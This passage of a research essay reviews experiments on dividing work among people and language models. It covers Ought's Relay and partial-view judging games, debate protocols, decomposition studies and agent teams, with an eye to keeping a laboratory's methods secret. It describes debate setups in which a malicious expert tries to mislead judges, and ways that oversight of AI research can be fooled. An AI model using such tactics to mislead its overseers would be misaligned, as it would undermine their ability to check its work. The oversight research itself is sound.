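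Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had also expected Relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, he guessed that dividing a hard five-hour problem into ten-minute turns would make it take more than 50 times as long, which is over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. He thought a 45-minute problem would be much more doable, but still found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, find the solution alone and leave instructions for the others to carry out. This is close to what the participant told Wentworth. Since the optimist and the pessimist both predicted poor results, the results do little to settle their disagreement.

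Shah is more hopeful about AI workers than about people. Copies of one model would have the same abilities and habits, and he expects less office politics among them. A developer could design a sophisticated protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas each new employee has to learn how an organization works. He suspects, without much confidence, that the Relay players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol beforehand. He would also have been more optimistic if each turn had lasted 30 minutes.

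Wentworth accepts the point about protocols, but says that if the case for dividing work rests on them, testing them on people should be a high priority. Shah also suggests that an enormous group of copies could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth doesn't accept this, because human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

They also disagree about how much of the trouble in organizations comes from conflicting interests. Wei Dai, who took part in the same debate, points out that economists' models of inefficient firms depend on people wanting different things. If copies of an AI model all wanted the same thing, most of that inefficiency should disappear. Wentworth replies that startups where he worked, with about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems.

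Another participant in the debate supports Wentworth with an example from the early pandemic. Members of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe, until they replaced their rules with a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted one another to report their risks honestly, but the charge still saved them a great deal of negotiation. Even people with the same goal need to tell each other how much their actions burden the others, and so would AI workers who each saw a different fragment of a project. With a price, they can do this in a single number without giving the reasons behind it, which is the kind of interface a laboratory with a secret would want.

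In a 2021 essay listed in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has worked on engineering teams, objects more directly to dividing work into small pieces. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they all understand much of the same material. He thinks the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time.

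In his previous job, Byrnes worked on algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person for each of these tasks. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser is to change the algorithm, but a worker who saw only the laser would keep trying to improve it. Similarly, a problem with a chip sometimes disappears once you discover that you slightly misunderstood the users' requirements.

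Byrnes concludes that if a worker knows the overall goal, the task has hardly been divided, and if the worker doesn't, the work will stall because most interesting tasks don't split cleanly. This overlooks workers who know the goal but not the method. An engineer can know that the team is building a cheaper microscope without knowing how a colleague plans to make the lens. The distinction matters a great deal for secrecy, because a laboratory's goals are often public (everybody wants a model that learns from less data) while its methods aren't. The laser example is harder to answer, because the engineer in it needs to know about the algorithm itself.

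It can also be impossible to know in advance which piece of knowledge someone will need. When a person in a meeting suggests an idea that a colleague tried last week without success, the colleague can say so. One critic compares factored cognition to a meeting at which everyone presents a report and then leaves. The colleague's failed attempt would help only if it were in the report or someone thought to ask about it. An orchestrator could keep a list of failed attempts and check each new idea against it, but the list would contain a valuable part of the recipe.

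### Designed workflows and small amounts of context

Two studies of paid online workers bear on Shah's suggestion that a good protocol would help. Hahn, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The Knowledge Accelerator*, built a system that collects information from the web and combines it into an article. Each worker does a small job and sees only part of the whole. The researchers designed the sequence of jobs in advance, and the software carries the overall structure from one stage to the next. The Relay players lacked this sort of preparation. The jobs can be planned in advance because an article on car repair and one on gardening can go through the same steps, from finding useful passages to grouping and editing them. The sources are also already written, so no worker has to run an experiment to find out what the next job should be.

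Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) studied writing, a task that depends more on one person's intentions. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* compares ways for an author to brief online workers who are helping with a text, weighing the effort each method takes the author against its value to the worker. For early drafts, stating the biggest problem with the text took the author little effort and was useful. For later drafts, highlighting the passages that needed work was more useful. In both cases the worker received a small amount of well-chosen context instead of a full account of the project, but the person who chose it had to know the whole text and its purpose.

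## Ought's experiments with judges who see only part

From March 2019, Ought's participants judged answers that experts had already written. They began with a game in which a judge questioned two experts about a text the judge couldn't read. In the next experiment, published in January 2020, experts wrote out whole arguments in advance, and each judge saw only one step.

### The 650-character game

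A typical game starts with the question of what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thinks of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, so never the whole review. Two experts have read all of it. One is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The game works like this:

1. Each expert proposes an answer.
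2. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing one of the answers.
3. Each question starts a new game. Both experts answer it, one of them honestly, and a new judge has to choose between the two replies. The new judge can ask further questions in the same way.
4. The questions stop when a judge chooses without asking anything. The choices then pass back up the tree until the first judge can decide.

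The malicious expert can't lie about the words of a quote or its position in the text. Suppose this expert says the reviewer loved the album and quotes the phrase "a staggering record", while the honest expert says the reviewer was disappointed. The first judge can ask which album the phrase describes. A second judge then has to choose between "this one" and "the band's previous one", and can ask for the sentence before the quote to decide. The first judge gets the answer without reading that sentence.

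Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. When it reported on the game in 2019, it had not yet shown that they could. By then more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week, more than the total for all the 2018 sessions.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge once people had rules and feedback on their results. Some interesting tactics did appear, but many suited only these particular rules or music reviews, and Ought's own staff also struggled to find strategies that would work elsewhere. One idea was for the judge to ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between them, and then follow it. But the malicious expert proposes a procedure too, so another judge has to decide which of the two to trust. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic needed to concentrate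 on the problem. Shah hopes that a developer could design one good protocol and give it to every AI worker, but somebody would have to find that protocol first.

The trees also grew too large, as they had in 2018. If every judge asks all six questions, there are 42 sub-questions after two levels (6 + 36) and 258 after three. In the most extreme case Ought describes, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for 42 sub-questions, and after more than two months the first judge still had no answer. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and concede everything else to each other.

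### Why one branch can be enough in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already explained how a single branch can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime.

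Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that this approach works very generally. In one of their constructions, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to a step she got wrong. If the computation has a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits (20 to find the step and three to check it), far less than Ought's 650 characters.

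The proof assumes that the honest debater plays perfectly and that every wrong result contains a wrong step the judge can check on its own. The second assumption holds for sums and logic circuits but may fail for an interpretation of a film review, because someone can reach a false conclusion from an accurate quote and a reasonable reading of it.

### Claims about film reviews

For the 2020 experiment, an expert read a randomly chosen review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support it, using quotes from the review and, in larger trees, subclaims with their own quotes. A second expert added rebuttal quotes, which might show that a supporting quote was out of context.

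Each tree had three versions, with depths of 0, 1 and 2. At depth 0 judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1 they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal. At depth 2 the argument had about four steps, and Ought showed each judge one of them. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim and all the subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if the subclaims were. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the judge sees everything the debaters wrote.

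At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. If four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if this figure is above the threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. If any step fails, the whole argument fails and the claim is rejected.

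Of Ought's 51 trees, 49 received enough judgments to analyse. Of those 49, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
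|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought says its analysis covers 49. The discrepancy is small, but so are the differences between the depths. Precision looks better at depth 2 than at depth 1 because the judges accepted one false claim instead of two. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims plus the rebuttal. Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly.

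A more serious problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. At depth 2 these were the 1st percentile and 23%. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate. The average tree received about 32 judgments, and one judge who was confident that a step was wrong could usually cause the whole claim to be rejected.

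Other settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which might seem more natural, precision at depth 2 fell to 0.60, recall was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55. To measure how well the method works, Ought would have had to choose the settings first and then apply them to new trees. Even then, the sampling error with 49 trees would be about 13 percentage points either way.

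However, judges who saw a single step did sometimes recognize a bad one. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, the weakest step scored below 25% in nine of the trees with false claims and in only one with a true claim. In the other 16 trees with false claims, no step scored that low.

The judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even where the expert had invented the claim. The experts found their false claims more obviously false than the judges did, as you would expect, since the experts had read the review.

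### Context spread across a text

Ought then looked at individual mistakes, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. By its count, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, though the precision it reports for these settings implies eight false claims accepted.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Both quotes are real, and someone who sees only them could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer means immature adults in their twenties. Various remarks in the review suggest this, such as a mention that one activist is a college graduate, but Ought found them hard to condense into a short rebuttal.

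In the general pattern Ought describes, the false claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the quote and the full review. Sometimes a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough to correct the judge, so the 200-character limit was slightly too low. In other cases the correcting context was spread through the whole review, which might run to 5,000 characters, and no short quote could have conveyed it.

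Many weak hints can together lower a probability from 60% to 10%. A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has to cut the odds by a factor of 13.5. Ten independent hints that each divide the odds by 1.3 would bring the probability to just under 10%. One such hint alone would bring it only from 60% to 54%.

If ten judges each see the quote with a different hint, and all ten say 54%, a majority vote accepts the claim. So does the weakest-link rule with a threshold of 50%, because the lowest estimate is 54%. Together the judges have seen all the evidence, but both rules discard most of it. Multiplying the effects of the hints would give the right answer, but only if the hints are independent. If all ten reflect the same sarcastic remark, multiplying their effects will make a true claim look false.

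True claims can fail in the same way. One film review describes a woman called Ruth who suffers a series of indignities, from a racist at the nursing home where she works to a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, but a judge who sees only one or two of its sentences has little reason to think that the reviewer liked the film. The judges rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, Ought blames ambiguous or indirect evidence that was hard to fit into a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight.

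Scattered evidence is a problem for a partial view only when there is a lot of it. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) distinguishes evidence scope (how much of a text you need) from evidence dispersion (the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence). If a review's first sentence names a character and its last gives her age, dispersion is at its maximum, but both sentences fit into a 200-character quote. The praise for Ruth's film, by contrast, is all in one place, but you need the whole paragraph.

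It may also be impossible to know in advance which passages a judge needs. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) asked readers of novels whether they could check a claim from a sentence or two, from a passage of up to four paragraphs, or only from information scattered through the book. It didn't try to mark where the evidence was, because hints elsewhere in the novel might also matter without the reader noticing. Anyone who prepares extracts for a judge has the same difficulty, and so do language models that check text in chunks. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets most of its improvement from checks on short chunks, but it can confirm some claims only by reading the whole text.

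### Missing evidence and complicated steps

Lack of context doesn't explain all of the mistakes. For eight of the nine false claims they accepted, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. There was no subclaim that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

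The judges saw all the subclaims, so a careful reader could have spotted the gap. But the expert who wrote the rebuttal couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote and there is no quote for something the review doesn't contain. Such gaps may also be easy to overlook when testing automated checkers. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that common tests mostly involve matching a claim to a passage, and much less often involve recognizing missing evidence.

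Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words. Each rebuttal would include supporting quotes and could itself be rebutted. The 24-character rebuttal "The activists are adults" would have settled the high-school question for any judge who believed it. Another judge would then have to check that statement, perhaps through subclaims about individual characters. This should work well for the activists, because each one's age can be supported separately. It is less clear what the subclaims would be for Ruth's film, where the praise lies in how the reviewer tells the story.

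### Judges who read the whole debate

A later experiment let experts explain things in their own words, though it didn't divide the judging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters and questions that required more than a sentence or two of context. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The judge could question them and decided when to stop.

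Judges saw about 3.5% of the story on average, or a little under 1,000 characters, and picked the right answer 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. A judge can therefore do well after seeing little of the source text, even when the relevant context is spread out, if people who know the whole text select and explain passages and an opponent can challenge them.

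The comparison with Ought's experiments isn't direct, because the texts and questions were different and each judge followed an entire debate. The 19 participants also had much more practice arguing. Twelve were undergraduates from a university debate team, and judges learned the correct answer after each debate. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, which suggests that some of the disagreement among Ought's judges came from lack of skill. Even so, in 46% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the honest debater left out or misused important evidence.

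Less experienced judges have done worse under tighter limits. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the text and one round of arguments, and the arguments didn't help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts read short AI debates about unfamiliar technologies, and their accuracy in judging claims rose from 41% to 58%.

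### Checking research in pieces

Research produces many claims like the one about the activists. Suppose an agent reports that a new order of training data improved a model, and quotes a log in which the score rises after the change. Elsewhere in the project's records, one note shows that the test questions changed in the same week, another that somebody restarted the run from a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), and a third that two bad runs are missing from the average. None of these notes alone would refute the claim, so a judge who sees the log and one of the notes will probably accept it.

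Unlike Ought's judges, a laboratory can produce new evidence. It can train the model twice, changing only the data order. The result fits in one sentence, and a judge can use it without knowing about the test questions or the missing runs. The film-review experiments therefore probably make divided checking look harder than it is for claims that an inexpensive experiment can settle. They are a better guide to claims that depend on interpreting a body of existing results, or for which another training run would cost too much.

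In other respects the reviews were easy. A person can read 5,000 characters in three or four minutes, so there was an expert for every text who knew the right answer. The experts worked for Ought, understood what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited a small tree. Ought warns that its results may be weak evidence about claims that require longer inferences. It also had so few participants that many judged several steps of the same tree, although it discarded judgments from people who said this had influenced them.

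In research, there may be nobody who can supply the right answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss how to check AI research on whether a new model is safe. They point out that after such a question is divided, some parts still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is to the behaviour of a different model. Dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard whether the parts are easier as an open question.

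Bowkis and colleagues also describe how ten correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion. If each paper offers some evidence that a model is safe, someone who treats them as independent will become very confident that it is. But if all ten rest on the same untested assumption, they provide much less evidence than they seem to. A judge who reads only one paper can't tell that the other nine share its assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for dividing judgments don't deal with this satisfactorily.

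With partial judgments, it is easier to estimate an AI system's average performance than to judge a single result. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance from weak judgments on tasks that no single expert can fully assess. A laboratory could use such an estimate to decide how far to trust its agents in general, but it would still need to know whether a particular result is right before building on it.

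Ought never reported the larger experiments that might have answered some of these questions. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarized the film-review findings for an online forum. Wei Dai later wrote there that the findings didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any follow-up.

A laboratory with a secret also has to consider which step each judge sees. Judges who compared quotes with a subclaim saw only a fragment of the argument. Judges at the top saw the root claim and all of its subclaims, so a thief who copied one of their transcripts would get the conclusion and an outline of the reasons for it in about 600 characters. Letting experts write rebuttals in their own words would probably make the verdicts more accurate, but a good rebuttal condenses what the expert knows about the whole text into a sentence or two, which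 would also be in the judge's transcript.

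## Language models answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Ought's Relay experiment had no comparison with people working alone. Researchers can easily make such a comparison with a language model by having the same model answer a question whole and then in pieces, and they can repeat this hundreds of times. When each worker is a single call to the model, it has access only to what is in its prompt and what the model learned in training.

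In the usual design, one model call divides the question into sub-questions, and new calls answer these without being given the original. A last call receives the original question with the sub-answers and combines them into one answer. Researchers then compare this answer with that of a single call that was given everything.

Dividing a question helps if the pieces are easier than the whole, and hurts if a worker lacks information it needs or an extra step goes wrong. Any change in accuracy is the net of these effects, so if accuracy stays the same, a large loss may have cancelled a large gain. Dividing also takes more model calls, so a fair test gives the undivided method a similar amount of computing, for example by letting it answer many times and keeping the most frequent answer.

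### Early experiments

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this approach with GPT-3, a 2020 model that could barely do arithmetic. The problems defined functions in terms of one another, so finding h(5) might require two values of g, each of which required two values of f. One call listed the values needed, separate calls worked them out, and another call combined them. On the simplest problems, accuracy was 22% with the problems split up this way and 3% without. With one more layer of functions, the figures were 6% and 0.6%, and with two more, they were 0.9% and zero.

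GPT-3 gained at least as much in absolute terms from working in steps within a single call. Its accuracy on the simplest expressions rose from 15% to 66% when it wrote out the intermediate steps of an ordinary calculation, with the whole problem in view. On word problems with five possible answers, it scored 21% to 22% whether or not it had seen worked solutions, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions left out the hardest part, turning the words into the right calculation.

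Measuring how much context helps requires separating the effect of dividing a question from the effect of isolating the workers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) separates these effects using an early version of Anthropic's Claude and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?", which is easy to divide because a worker counting the members of one band doesn't need to know about the other.

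| How the model answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only, after seeing examples | 79.7% |
| Free step-by-step reasoning in one call | 86.0% |
| Sub-questions, all answered in one call | 85.6% |
| Sub-questions, each answered in a separate call | 81.8% |

Breaking the reasoning into sub-questions lowered scores by only 0.4 points. Isolating the workers lowered them by another 3.8 points, which is more than chance would easily explain with 1,200 questions. The loss appeared on all four tests, but the differences between tests are too small to interpret with 300 questions each.

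Part of the loss may come from badly written sub-questions. A worker who hasn't read about the first band can't answer "How many members did the other band have?" Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer in isolation, and added examples to the prompt to discourage this. Better sub-questions might recover some of the 3.8 points without giving the workers any more of the original question.

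Answering sub-questions separately also made the model less sensitive to misleading cues in the original prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by 16 points when the model answered all the sub-questions in one call, but by less than 4 when it answered each in a separate context that did not include the cue.

### Passing results from one worker to the next

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) made isolation an explicit rule. The model call that divides a problem is told in its prompt that it manages several workers, who will see neither the original problem nor each other's pieces. It must therefore copy everything a worker needs into that worker's instruction. A worker can divide its own piece further, but does so without being told what the piece is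 for.

Later pieces can use earlier results. One example in the prompt asks who the brother of the Sultan of Brunei is married to, and divides this into three questions:

1. Who is the Sultan of Brunei?
2. Who is the brother of [answer to 1]?
3. Who is married to [answer to 2]?

A program inserts each answer into the next question before sending it out. The only information the last worker receives from the earlier ones is a man's name, which appears in its question. Its prompt doesn't mention Brunei or a sultan, though the worker may recognize the name.

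Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. In the letter task, the model had to pick out a given letter, such as the third, from every word in a list. In the length task, it had to replace each word with its number of letters and then reverse the list, so that "apple, fig, pear" becomes "4, 3, 5". They used 100 problems for each list length and gave the undivided method a similar amount of computing.

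Dividing the task didn't improve accuracy on short lists. In the letter task, the divided method overtook the undivided one at between 20 and 50 words per list when the prompts included examples of the same task, and at between 10 and 20 words when they included only general examples. In the length task, it did so at between 5 and 7 words. But the divided method also became less accurate as the lists grew, as its results on the letter task show.

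| Words in the list | With examples of the same task | With general examples only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% |
| 50 | 80% | 42% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% |

Lack of context probably doesn't explain this decline, because the words and the position of the letter are all a worker needs. With general examples and 90 words, the model divided the list correctly every time, solved 90% of the smallest pieces and merged 81% of the results correctly. Each problem took about 26 calls, and one wrong letter in any of them usually made the final answer wrong.

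The workers did lack context when the model linked two pieces incorrectly. If it wrote the placeholder for an earlier answer in the wrong format, the program didn't recognize it, and a worker could receive the instruction "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The combining call sometimes made up for these errors because it had the problem in its input and solved it directly. This works only if that call has the full problem and can solve it alone, in which case the problem didn't need to be divided.

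Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that, when no such rescue happens, the final answer can't be right more often than the dividing and combining steps are both right. If a model divides a problem correctly 95% of the time and combines the answers correctly 90% of the time, the divided method can reach at most 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, even with perfect workers. A single call that solves the problem 86% of the time would do better. They warn that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, may not divide readily.

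Workers also lack different information in the two tasks. In the letter task, the model can split the list and repeat the original instruction for each part, so every worker knows the task and lacks only the other words. As expected, the number of calls grew with the length of the list. In the length task, the model made about nine calls per problem whether the list had 5 words or 20, which suggests that it divided the work by step. A worker asked to reverse "5, 3, 4" cannot know that these numbers are word lengths.

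### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting among workers to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, you move a stack of disks, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. You can move only one disk at a time, and you can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier work had found that leading models could write out the whole solution for five or six disks but failed almost completely beyond that.

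Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call. Its prompt contained:

- the rules and the goal, with a solved example for three disks
- the complete strategy
- the previous move
- the current position of all 20 disks

Under the strategy, a worker moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The worker returns its move and the new position, which go into the next worker's prompt.

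A worker near the end has almost no information about the million moves before it, but all it needs from them is the current position of the disks. The description of that position never gets longer as the moves add up. Ought's Relay players had no such summary of their progress.

The system called the model at least three times for each step and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made a mistake roughly once in a thousand steps. If those mistakes are independent, the system would solve the whole puzzle only about a third of the time with a required lead of two votes, but 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because both were signs of errors in the model's reasoning.

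The system made every move correctly. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds because the model kept making similar mistakes. In some wrong answers, it read the list of disks on a peg backwards and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues see errors like this as an open problem for the method.

Solving the puzzle took more than three million calls. Even the shortest answer in the first round of voting used 256 tokens (words or parts of words) for a single move. An ordinary program can produce the entire solution in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues know this and chose the puzzle to test reliability. They calculate that using a small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They also show that giving each worker more moves would have made voting much more expensive, because two workers are less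 likely to return identical answers when each makes a hundred moves instead of one.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (following it). They tested only execution, supplying the strategy in advance and defining what counted as a step. In a preliminary experiment, the model also decided how to divide the work. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. But many textbooks teach long multiplication, so during training the model had probably seen many ways to divide the problem.

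They suggest that giving each worker a narrow view could make AI systems easier to audit and control. But it would not have kept this method secret, because every prompt contained the full strategy and a thief would have needed only one of the three million transcripts to learn it.

### Separating missing context from confusion

When a divided task fails, it is often unclear whether the workers lacked context or made mistakes with the context they had. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, try to separate these causes. They cut a long text into pieces, give each piece to a worker, and have a manager (another call) combine the reports. They distinguish three sources of error:

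- **Cross-part dependence.** The answer depends on connections between the pieces, so even perfect reports would leave out something essential.
- **Model error.** A worker makes mistakes with its own piece, and makes more of them as the piece gets longer.
- **Merging error.** The manager combines good reports badly.

The system's final score, as a share of a perfect one, is the product of three fractions. Suppose an ideal manager with perfect reports could reach 90% of a perfect score, the actual manager gets 95% of that, and the workers' mistakes reduce the result by a further 20%. The system then scores 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 68%. Better models can raise the last two fractions, but raising the first requires changing how the text is divided or what the workers report.

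Xu and colleagues vary the size of the pieces and compare the scores, because measuring the fractions directly would require a set of perfect reports, which nobody has. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The scoring method differs between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Whole text in one call | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best piece size |
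|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 (4,000) |
| Summarize the text | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) |

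Model error explains the first row. The same model looked up values perfectly in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and made errors only in longer ones. The workers lose nothing by each seeing only a piece of the text, because one worker has the right key and the others can report that they don't.

On the open questions, the multiple-choice questions and the summaries, the model did best when the text was split into medium-sized pieces. It did worse with pieces of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) than with the whole novel-length text in one call, even though those pieces were roughly ten times as long as Ought's 400-character limit allowed. Some of this loss may have come from merging errors, because the manager had to combine 128 reports.

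In the masked-character task, the script hides one character's name, and the model has to work out who it is from how the others talk to and about that person. Dividing the script didn't help at all. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference, which suggests the missing clues were further away. But the model got only 18% right even with the whole script, so this is better evidence that the task was hard for the model than of how much harder division made it.

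The table's results for the best piece sizes slightly overstate how well the divided method works, because Xu and colleagues found those sizes by trying every size on the full set of texts. They also showed that trying each size on only five texts usually identifies one that is nearly as good. A laboratory could run a similar small trial to find how far it can reduce its workers' context before results get worse.

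Xu and colleagues also prove that dividing a text must work better than a single call once the text is long enough. The proof assumes that the task can be divided and that a single call's losses grow faster than in proportion to the text's length. Their models date from 2024 or earlier. If newer ones handle long texts better, dividing the texts helps less, but even a perfect worker can't report a clue that is in another worker's piece.

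The workers' instructions mattered too. Suppose two workers have to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one receives 1, 5 and 9 while the other receives 2, 6 and 8. If each reports its own second-smallest number, the manager gets 5 and 6 and can't recover the right answer, which is 2. Xu and colleagues' planner, a model call that writes the instructions, instead had each worker report its two smallest numbers. Writing that instruction requires information about how the manager will use the reports, which the workers themselves don't need.

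These workers could not see the rest of the text, but the planner told them the purpose of their work. For one multiple-choice question, for example, it told them what the question was about and listed all the possible answers.

### Tasks that tolerated near-blind workers

Workers who saw very little did well at looking up values, picking out letters and moving disks. For these tasks, it was possible to specify in advance exactly what each worker should return, fit everything the worker needed into a short instruction, and combine the results almost mechanically. Workers did less well on questions about a long text when each saw only a small piece, because nobody could know in advance which distant passage would matter.

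Whether dividing a task protects a secret depends largely on what the workers don't know. The Hanoi workers didn't know the history and the letter workers didn't know the rest of the list, but both knew the method. A laboratory with a secret rule for choosing training documents could divide a million documents among a thousand workers, and they would probably do the job well, but each would need to know the rule.

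The laboratory would have to divide the rule itself to protect it. One worker could rate how clearly each document is written and another could count its factual claims, while a program combined the two scores using secret weights. This resembles the length task and the question about the Sultan's brother, in which workers can do their step without knowing its purpose. There is less evidence for this kind of division, mainly a loss of about four points on general-knowledge questions and a gain on lists of up to 20 words.

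The laboratory can divide a rule this way only after it has found it, and none of these experiments asked workers who see little to find one.

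## Teams of agents compared with single agents

Each worker in the experiments above answered one question and stopped. Agents can exchange messages while they work, so each member of a team can learn information it lacked at the start. Researchers test how well this works by giving the same task to a team and to a single agent that sees all the information.

The team could do worse than the single agent for any of three reasons. An agent may lack a fact it needs and have no way to get it. A teammate may have the fact but not pass it on, or pass it on to an agent that ignores it. Or each member may have too little computing, because the team has the same budget as the single agent and spends part of it on messages. Only the first problem is an unavoidable result of secrecy. A laboratory can pay for more computing and write better rules for communication, though better communication often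 means each agent learns more.

Messages between agents can use up a large share of a token budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message about twice, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it. If five agents work in a chain on a budget of 10,000 tokens, and each sends 500 tokens to the next, the four messages use 4,000 tokens. That leaves 1,200 for each agent's own work, while a single agent would have all 10,000.

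### Parallel and sequential work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs go into one answer without any comparison
- agents that work for an orchestrator
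- agents that debate as equals
- agents that work for an orchestrator but can also message each other

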